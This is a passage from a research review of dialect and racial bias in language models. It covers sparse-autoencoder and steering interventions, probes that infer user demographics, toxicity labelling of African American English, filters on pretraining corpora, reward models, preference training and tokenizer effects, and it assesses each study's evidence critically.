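Tumurchuluun and colleagues intervened with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal state using many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the state from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as old age or kinship, and a researcher can switch it off separately.

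The team used four existing sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers. Of 139 Llama features with a published description, 123 matched the category the team had selected them for. The team then switched off features one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, another set of stereotypes, in English, Spanish and Dutch.

| Sparse autoencoder | Features active at once | Features tested | Average change in bias | Tests in which bias fell |
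|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 of 32,768 | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 of 16,384 | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 of 32,768 | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 of 32,768 | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

Llama-Scope and Llama-Multi are autoencoders for the same model, but only Llama-Scope's features had a noticeable average effect. Bias fell significantly in 9.6% of the tests with Llama-Scope and 1.8% of those with Llama-Multi, while chance alone would produce about 2.5% at the usual threshold. The multilingual autoencoders are also hardly sparse. About 82% of Qwen-Multi's features are active at once, so switching off one of them may change very little.

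A feature's apparent meaning did not predict its effect on bias. Switching off Llama-Scope's disability features increased bias by 0.280 on average, while switching off Gemma-Scope's reduced it. Some of these features may support answers that go against the stereotype.

Only 6% to 18% of features had stable effects across languages, and none did across social categories. A feature counted as stable if its effects varied by less than half their average size. For example, changes of −0.10, −0.12 and −0.08 in three languages would qualify, but −0.10, 0.02 and −0.03 would not. A correction that works in English may therefore fail in Dutch, although noise can also make very small effects look unstable.

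Other studies have found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. D'Souza's student thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), identified the neurons that contributed most to a probe's accuracy in small GPT-2 and Llama models. Switching them off barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that the kind of identity a model represented most accurately was not the one with the clearest effect on its predictions.

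### Names on mortgage applications

A model can also treat two groups equally while its internal states differ between them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and loan, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Gemma approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, approving just the White applicant in 12 and just the Black applicant in 10.

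Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the internal state for the White name from the one for the Black name in every pair, and averaged the results at each layer. They added this average difference to the model's state while it read an application:

new state = old state + α × average difference

The multiplier α sets the strength of the push. An α of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 approved applications with White names in the sample into denials. Gemma's decisions can therefore depend on a direction derived from names, even though its decisions without the push hardly differed between the groups.

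The average difference was about 1% of the size of a typical state, so multiplying it by 40 produces a change about 40% as large as the state itself. A name alone would never cause a change that large. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with differences between two Black names or two White names, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same α changed the state less. A random direction of the same length as the original difference would be a better comparison.

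The size of the state also complicates the claim that the model amplifies race from layer to layer. The average difference grew from near 0 to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, but it was about 1% of the state's size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so most of the growth between those layers reflects the growth of the whole state. When the researchers added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, an α of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They take this as a sign that the late layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision, but the vector from layer 46 may have worked better because it is much longer.

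The effect seemed to go only one way. Pushing denied applications with Black names towards White names produced few approvals. But the two directions aren't directly comparable, because Gemma denied about 73% of all applications, and a push that merely disrupts the model might favour denial, the more common answer. A fairer comparison would be to push *approved* applications with Black names towards White names. The paper's design includes this test, but it appears to describe the result as if those applications had been denied.

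Other models behaved differently, so the one-sided effect in Gemma is not a general rule about how models treat Black applicants. In Qwen2.5 14B, the push affected applications with Black names most. Llama 3.1 8B's results are hard to interpret because it stopped giving coherent answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four of Gemma's layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race. They suggest information about race may be spread over many features, or their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. An audit that looks only for a "race feature" could therefore miss a direction that changes decisions.

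They conclude that the model suppresses biased associations. But the internal difference could simply encode that the names differ. As with the claim that feedback conceals prejudice against AAE speakers, this conclusion has not been tested by disabling whatever supposedly blocks the difference.

### Inferring who the user is

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested less direct cues than names, such as a user saying that miso soup is their favourite food. They trained probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or class, or gave no such information. They then applied the probes to simulated conversations in which users mentioned only stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and traits.

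The probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. But when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the inference. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

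The probe may overstate how firmly a model has inferred the user's race. It might respond only to the association between "miso soup" and Asia, regardless of who eats the soup. The researchers also added "I think the race of this user is" before reading the internal state, which prompts the model to infer race when it might not have done so otherwise. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) addressed part of this problem by training probes on introductions that also described other people, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to distinguish the user from anyone else in the conversation.

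Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probe's weights to change the model's internal state. When a user had stated an identity, pushing the state towards that identity countered the effect of conflicting stereotypes. But when the user had not stated one, pushing the state towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. Probe weights that predict a model's state well may therefore be unreliable for controlling it.

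Dialect may not work like other cues to race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, and indicated in several ways that the user was Black. Changes in the advice caused by a name correlated with those caused by an explicit label at about 0.84 on average. Changes caused by AAE correlated with those caused by other cues at only about 0.49. This suggests that models don't respond to AAE simply as a sign that the user is Black. But names and labels appeared in a separate note before the question, while AAE changed the question itself, which may account for some of the difference.

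### A direction for dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether changing an internal dialect direction affects a model's output. This goes further than showing that a probe can tell AAE from SAE, which would not be surprising, since the two varieties use different words and grammar. The study uses tweets in AAE and a Gemini model's translations of them into SAE. The researchers averaged the difference between the internal states for 7,000 pairs, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did for names, and added the average at four layers chosen for their effect on the model's preference between dialects.

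The models chose between an AAE and an SAE continuation of a text. For instance, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Adding the dialect direction raised the share of AAE choices after AAE text from 29.5–43.8% to 50.1–66.2% across the six models, and changed their choices after SAE text by less than three percentage points. Three native AAE speakers also compared continuations without knowing which came from the altered models. They judged the altered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%.

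This is good evidence that the direction affects which variety a model writes, but the size of the effect is less certain. Gemma 3 chose AAE after AAE text 63.4% of the time in the study's main test, but only 42.9% in the intervention's test set, before the intervention was applied. That gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of 2,000 pairs, so the two tests must differ in some other way. The direction may also capture more than dialect, because a Gemini translation is probably tidier than the original tweet.

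The intervention also made the models more consistent when labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The share of pairs whose two versions got the same label rose from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1 70B. Greater agreement, like equal scores, does not necessarily mean better labels.

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for Arabic. Adding a direction made models answer standard Arabic prompts in a dialect, while changing only the neurons associated with the dialect did not. Those neurons separated standard Arabic from the dialects much more sharply than one dialect from another. A similar pattern in German could help explain why models applied much the same stereotype to all seven dialects Bui and colleagues tested, but no one has checked whether German shows it.

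None of these experiments changes a dialect direction and then measures how the model describes the speaker. A researcher could give a model the sentence "she be drinking", remove the dialect direction from its internal states, and check whether "lazy" becomes less probable. For comparison, the researcher could instead remove a direction for race, found from users who state their race. If "lazy" became less probable only when the researcher removed the dialect direction, the model would be reacting to the dialect without first inferring that the speaker is Black.

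## African American English in training data and preference training

A model that associates "she be drinking" with laziness learned that association in training, which people influence at several points. They label posts as offensive or harmless, build the filters that select web pages for training data, and record the preferences used to train reward models. If people or filters treat AAE less favorably at any of these points, the finished model may do the same.

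### Toxicity labels

In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in the labels used to train classifiers.

They examined two collections of tweets that online workers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and one with about 100,000. To find the AAE tweets, they used a detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. It combines the words in a tweet with census data on who lives where to estimate the probability that the tweet is AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in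 the larger one.

Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not called offensive, the first network flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in English typical of White users. The corresponding figures for the second network's "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%. The pattern also held for tweets from outside the two collections, where the first network gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, about twice the figure for White users' English.

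Part of this could reflect real differences between the tweets. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets are not a typical sample. The team acknowledges that its comparison on outside tweets assumes people are no more abusive in one dialect than in another.

An experiment with 1,351 tweets avoids both problems because it used the same tweets throughout and varied only the instructions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and some were also told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

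| Information given to workers | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered annotators' ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly reduced how often annotators took offence themselves. About 75% of the annotators were White, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't show which set of labels is more accurate.

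The labels also depend on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and a second group of 173 rated 571 posts. People who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate AAE as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. Most datasets combine a few workers' ratings into one label, which removes this disagreement from the classifier's training data.

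Other studies found the same bias in more datasets and in a newer classifier. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 test by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. With all five collections, the classifiers labeled AAE as abusive more often. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. On average, it scored AAE 1.8 times as high as SAE for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Both identity hate scores could be very small, so the ratio does not mean that the classifier often flags AAE as identity hate.

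### AAE in pretraining corpora

Developers clean pretraining text with toxicity classifiers and other filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AAE appears in 12 public collections of such text, known as *corpora*, by counting the documents for which the 2016 detector rated AAE the most likely category. These are some of the results.

| Corpus | Example of a model trained on it | Documents flagged as AAE |
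|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | | 0.18% |
| Dolma | OLMo 1 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | | 0.11% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 0.08% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | OpenLlama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | | 0.0009% |

Apart from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages included as a baseline, the AAE shares range from 0.007% to 0.18%. Deas and colleagues say AAE is underrepresented compared with the US population. The population benchmark is probably too high, since many AAE speakers use SAE when they write for the public, but the shares are still very small.

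The true shares may be lower still. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics checked a sample of 1,054 flagged texts from C4. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those given 0.9 or more, the lowest rate of any probability band. Many of the detector's mistakes were lists of search terms and artists such as Lil Wayne. Weighting each band by its number of documents gives an overall figure of about 42%. If this held for all flagged documents, AAE's share of C4 would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. However, the count leaves out documents written mostly in SAE that contain a little AAE.

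The annotators judged 51% of the AAE they found unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and 70% of that did not seem to come from a human at all. The rest included companies' social media posts, with lines like "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. Some of the 51% may still be genuine, because in the team's earlier work, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or not human.

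About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The team considers this an underestimate because the search missed altered spellings, but eight tokens may be only six or seven ordinary words, so some matches could be coincidences. Lyrics are a performance and differ from everyday speech. If lyrics make up an unusually large share of the AAE in training data, that could help explain why the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study associated the dialect with singers and musicians, although no one has tested this.

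The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to write. These percentages are much less reliable than the others. The annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, so three other annotators might have produced a very different percentage.

### Filters that remove AAE

C4's developers removed pages that contained terms from a block list of mostly obscene words. Compared with a version of C4 made without this step, the filtered corpus has about 8% fewer documents overall (365 million instead of 395 million) and about 37% fewer documents flagged as African American English (280,604 instead of 447,032).

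The list removed many texts that the annotators found inappropriate or stereotyped, but it also changed the kind of AAE that remained. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common AAE construction before filtering and far less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that such changes may affect some speakers more than others, depending on their region and class.

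Newer filters score each document instead of looking for forbidden words. Many are small classifiers trained to separate text that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or books, from ordinary web pages. Others rely on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that score well for educational content, and its share of AAE is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

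Deas and colleagues ran 16 of these filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half flagged as AAE and half as White Americans' English. Thirteen, including the filters for toxicity and for identifying English, gave the AAE half lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAE.

A serious weakness of this test is that its result may reflect junk pages more than dialect. The test used only documents to which the detector gave an AAE probability of at least 0.8. In C4, less than a third of the texts in that range contained any AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents were lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter should reject. The "AAE" documents were also about a third shorter on average.

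The team also ran the filters on real AAE from three sources: conversation transcripts, tweets and lyrics. Most filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets above lyrics. But the test had no SAE from these kinds of sources for comparison, so it cannot show a penalty for the dialect. A better test would run the filters on the 2,019 matched tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural AAE are rare online.

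### Reward models

After pretraining, a reward model can influence which replies a language model learns to give. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models of about 2 to 20 billion parameters on 1,843 items from the RewardBench benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and a reward model is right when it scores the preferred reply higher.

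The team used a program to rewrite the prompts and both replies in AAE. Ten of its rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had checked the rules in earlier work, rating texts with the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE version, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For the SAE prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but for the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave the PIN as "1234".

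Mire and colleagues describe the loss as weaker agreement with human preferences. But they did not ask people to choose again after the rewriting, and some of the original "preferences" only record that one reply came from a stronger model than the other. The experiment also had no control with random errors or another dialect, and any change that makes the text less natural might lower the score by a few points.

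### Rule-made and human-written AAE

The team next compared the scores that reward models gave to the SAE and AAE versions of the same reply. They also scored 2,365 human-written pairs, most of which were the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' experiment. The last two columns give Cohen's d, which is positive when the SAE versions score higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy, SAE | Change with AAE | d, rule-made AAE | d, human-written pairs |
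|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 0.79 | −0.02 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.89 | −0.04 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.74 | −0.05 | 0.47 | −0.65 |

All 17 reward models preferred SAE when the AAE was generated by rules, with effects from 0.44 to 1.03. When people wrote the pairs, six models preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE and two had no significant preference. The large penalty for AAE therefore appears only with the rule-generated text.

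This could mean that the reward models were reacting to awkward text, or that the human-written pairs are a poor test, because reward models are designed to score replies to prompts and here they scored tweets without prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that synthetic AAE usually underestimates the effects of the real dialect, but in this experiment the synthetic text had the larger effect. Testing with prompts and replies written by AAE speakers would show which explanation is right.

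Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour replies in the user's dialect. After an AAE prompt, all 17 models scored the SAE reply higher than the AAE one, with an average effect of 0.57, compared with 0.62 after an SAE prompt. The prompt's dialect therefore made little difference, and training with these reward models would probably move conversations towards SAE. The AAE in this test also came from the program, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

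A preference for SAE replies may match what some users want. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues, in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that wrote in SAE. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their AAE, and wanted to choose when the model used the dialect. Someone may be happy to get advice in SAE but still object when a model rewrites their own message.

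Haq and Saldías interpret the reward model results as evidence that preference training actively reinforces dialect bias. The results support this for the style of replies, but less clearly for judgements of people, because a reward model can favour SAE replies without scoring AAE speakers as lazy or stupid. Mire and colleagues also did not train a language model with any of the 17 reward models to see what it would learn.

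### Changing the training of one model

The studies of labels, corpora and reward models make the data a plausible cause of dialect bias, but none measures how much of a language model's judgement the data explains. Sap and colleagues tested small toxicity classifiers, Deas and colleagues examined the text in corpora, and Mire and colleagues examined the scores reward models give to replies. A shortage of AAE in the data would easily explain why a model misreads the dialect, but less easily why the dialect makes "lazy" more probable.

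Comparing finished models can't show whether less AAE in the training data leads to more bias. T5 learned from C4, where the detector flagged 0.07% of documents as AAE, and RoBERTa learned partly from OpenWebText, where it flagged 0.03%. RoBERTa had the stronger stereotype in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, but the two models also differ in design, size and the rest of their training text. If a researcher instead changes one part of a single model's training, any difference beyond random variation must come from that change.

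Barnhart and colleagues did this for preference training. They started with the version of Llama 3 8B that had only been through pretraining, and used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They trained it separately with three methods:

- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.
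- *Odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO) uses the same pairs but makes no comparison with the starting model.
- *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) has the model write several replies to a prompt. A reward model scores them, and training makes a reply more probable if it scored above the average of the others.

DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair of replies:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(chosen now / chosen at start) − log(rejected now / rejected at start)])

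"Chosen" and "rejected" are the probabilities of the two replies, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With β set to 1, the bracket is 0 at the start of training, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the bracket is log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Nothing in the formula refers to dialect or to speakers, so DPO on this dataset can change what the model associates with AAE speakers only as a side effect.

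### Bias before and after

The team measured covert bias using Hofmann and colleagues' tweets and log ratio, and averaged the results from the matched and unmatched settings. As before, a positive score means the model associates a word more strongly with AAE. Because training can shift the scores of all words together, the table also gives the difference in scores between unfavourable and favourable traits, and between low-prestige and high-prestige jobs.

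| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Gap | Low-prestige jobs | High-prestige jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.048 | −0.055 | 0.103 |
| DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.088 | −0.344 | 0.432 |
| ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.076 | 0.118 |
| RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.009 | −0.150 | 0.159 |

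No method reduced either gap. Even Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained far more extensively, has larger gaps than the original model. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the covert bias comes from pretraining and that preference training barely changes it. The first claim is well supported for Llama 3, since the model already had the bias before preference training began.

It is less certain that preference training made the bias worse. After DPO, the gap for traits more than doubled and the gap for jobs quadrupled. However, the team did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the increase may be due to chance. The average change in job scores was also about ten times as large with unmatched tweets as with matched ones, so the trained model may have been reacting partly to the tweets' subjects.

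For the published version of their study, Barnhart and colleagues checked whether the training had worked by having two reward models score 1,000 replies from each trained model. DPO raised the average score on both, by about a quarter of the difference between the original Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct. It was the only method that clearly worked, and it also produced the largest increases in bias. ORPO and RLOO did not clearly raise the scores, so their small effect on some measures of bias is weak evidence that successful preference training would leave bias unchanged.

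The RLOO result does not show whether training with a biased reward model passes on its bias. The paper's main text names OffsetBias as the reward model, which preferred SAE in Mire and colleagues' experiments, and the gaps hardly changed after RLOO. But an appendix names a different reward model, and the trained model's scores barely improved on that one and fell on OffsetBias. The gaps may therefore have persisted because the model learned almost nothing from its reward model, including any preference for SAE.

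Mistral 7B's covert scores changed less than Llama 3's after DPO, but its reward scores did not improve, so this too may show only that the training had little effect. Barnhart and colleagues also found that Llama 3's associations changed less when they first trained it to follow instructions, and they conclude that such training "calcifies" bias. However, the two DPO runs used different batch sizes and optimisers (the procedures that update a model's weights), and either difference could have made the changes smaller. All the runs adjusted only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might change its associations more.

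The experiment fits Hofmann and colleagues' argument that no part of the usual training reduces covert prejudice. It is less informative about overt prejudice because the overt test used only four terms for each race and gave noisy results.

### Preference data in AAE

To test whether more exposure to AAE would help, Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 items from the preference data into the dialect. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on the translations alone and another on an equal mix of translations and originals. The general pattern of covert bias remained in both copies.

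Training on the translations alone raised the average trait score by 0.157 for matched tweets and 0.257 for unmatched ones. The increases were smaller with the mix, at 0.106 and 0.143. Barnhart and colleagues suggest that longer training of this kind might eventually change the bias. But the average includes both "brilliant" and "lazy", so a higher score does not mean that the model associated AAE speakers with more favorable traits.

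This training might not help because the chosen and rejected replies in the translated data are both in AAE. A model can learn from them which of two AAE replies is more helpful, but the data include no comparisons between AAE and SAE speakers. The fine-tuning in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* did aim for equal ratings of matched tweets, and it partly succeeded. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets, which concern general harmlessness and safety, should not be expected to remove covert bias completely. They tested whether ordinary preference training removes this bias as a by-product, and for Llama 3 it did not.

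## Dialect gaps from tokenizer to output

People who write in AAE may also get worse answers from a model, regardless of what it associates with them. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of this gap at each stage of a model, from the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens, to the final answer. The study measures how much harder AAE is for models to process and how often models answer correctly, but not how they judge the speaker. A model could solve an AAE speaker's maths problem and still associate the speaker with laziness, so these results are only indirectly relevant to covert bias.

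### Reasoning questions in two dialects

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tests accuracy with a benchmark called ReDial. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote 1,216 questions on programming, maths, logic and planning in AAE. Each question has a known answer, so a lower score in AAE means more mistakes. Across the 13 models tested in late 2024, average accuracy fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. On the planning questions, GPT-4o fell from 78.3% to 31.2% when it answered directly, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% when it reasoned step by step.

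Yang repeated the test on newer models with 1,200 of the questions, partly corrected and turned into multiple choice. These are some of the scores with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.9 | 50.2 |

All eight models in this test did worse in AAE, with or without the reasoning.

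Some of the errors are misreadings. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name. But rewriting the questions in AAE may also have made some of them vaguer. One AAE version has "wrap it up" where the SAE has "encode the answer", and a programmer who speaks AAE might not know that this means encoding. Giving both versions to AAE speakers would show how much of the gap comes from such changes.

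Memorisation is another possible explanation. The SAE questions come from public benchmarks, several of which have been online since 2021, so models may have seen their exact wording in training. The AAE versions are new. Yang also restored the original SAE wording of many questions and had GPT-5 Mini correct the grammar of others, which may have made the SAE questions more familiar and tidier. It would be fairer to compare the AAE versions with new SAE paraphrases written by people.

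Studies that generate dialect text by rule avoid rewording, but they can understate or overstate the gap. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports losses of up to 20% on multiple-choice questions. Three constructions explain most of the loss in several dialects: "it" for "there", as in "it's a man at the door", leaving out "is" or "are", and "y'all". When Lin and colleagues inserted AAE grammar into ReDial by rule, models lost less accuracy than on the human-written AAE. Mire and colleagues found the reverse for reward models, which penalised rule-made AAE much more than human-written AAE.

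### How a tokenizer splits a word

Most current tokenizers build their list of tokens from a large sample of text, starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. A common word like "building" ends up as one token, but "buildin'" may stay split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. The model then has to derive the word's meaning from three embeddings instead of one.

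Yang compared AAE tweets with their SAE translations using seven tokenizers, including GPT-5's. The AAE versions needed about seven more tokens per hundred words. This makes AAE slightly more expensive for users who pay by the token, but extra tokens don't seem to be what makes a dialect hard to predict. The next table covers rule-made versions of the same stories. Its last column shows each version's perplexity relative to the SAE original, where higher means worse prediction.

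| Variety | Tokens, compared with SAE | Perplexity, as a multiple of SAE's |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | More | 1.46 |
| Appalachian English | More | 2.10 |
| AAE | More | 3.13 |
| Indian English | Fewer | 3.99 |
| Singaporean English | Fewer | 4.92 |

The two varieties that need fewer tokens than SAE are the ones that models predict worst. Yang also notes that the varieties with longer token sequences belong to groups with lower incomes in the United States. This may well be a coincidence, since there are only six varieties, including SAE, and no obvious mechanism.

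### Text one character at a time

To separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the rest of the model, Yang used a method from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model's list of tokens includes single characters, so a researcher can enter a word one character at a time ("b", "u", "i", "l" and so on) without changing the model. "Building" and "buildin'" then both have eight tokens. If splitting words into the usual tokens caused the accuracy gap on ReDial, the gap should close.

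When Yang fed text in as characters to nine Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. The models were also less certain about the next token in the AAE version of a question in 93.0% of pairs, however the text was split. Yang writes in the introduction that feeding in characters narrowed this gap in certainty, but describes the changes as inconsistent in the detailed results.

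Feeding a model text as separate characters disturbs it in other ways, which makes small changes in the gap hard to detect. Zheng and colleagues found that three models kept between 62% and 91% of their usual performance. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 92% of words it received as characters. But when given a misspelled word and a correct word split into characters, it identified the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It apparently treats character-split text as full of spelling mistakes, in SAE as much as in AAE.

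A more basic limit is that these models were trained on text tokenized in the usual way. If "buildin'" was split into three tokens throughout training, a model may have learned less about it than about "building", and giving the model characters afterwards can't undo that. The experiment is good evidence that splitting words at inference is not the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the tokenizer during training.

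Yang also trained linear probes to tell whether a question was in AAE or SAE from the model's internal state as it answers. The probes were right at least 99.0% of the time with normal tokens and at least 86.4% when the text was split into characters. This accuracy is unsurprising, because "she running" lacks an "is" however the text is split, and it does not show that dialect information makes the answer worse.

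### Models trained with different tokenizers

Training models that differ only in their tokenizers avoids the main weakness of the character test. For *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained small BERT encoders with 110 million parameters, varying only the tokenizer. They tested each model on four language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They repeated the tasks with simulated typos, and with the text converted by rule into one of five dialects, including AAE. The table gives the average score for each size of token list.

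| Tokens on the list | Original | Dialect | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 69.8 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 68.4 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 68.3 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 67.4 |

The loss from dialect is between 1.8 and 2.0 points in every row. The loss from typos doubles, from 6.9 points with the shortest list to 14.0 with the longest, so the test can detect an effect of the tokenizer where there is one. Building the list from tweets didn't help with dialect either. That model lost 2.4 points, while one whose list came from Wikipedia lost 1.4.

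However, the dialect rules mostly change grammar, and a tokenizer should matter more for spellings like "buildin'", as the typo results suggest. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for the tokenizer. They found that tokenizer design affected robustness to altered text more than model size or training length did. The alterations include typing errors and odd characters in five languages, but not AAE. Comparing how well these 14 models predict AAE and SAE versions of a text would directly test the tokenizer's role in training.

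The best predictor of how well a model handles dialects may depend on the task. In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) compared two measures, how evenly the tokenizer splits the varieties and how evenly the model predicts them. The first measure was the better predictor for tasks that depend on grammar and word forms, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage. The second was better for identifying a text's topic. These are correlations, so they don't show that uneven splitting causes the errors.

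### Extra prediction loss on AAE

Developers measure how badly a model predicts a token by its *loss*:

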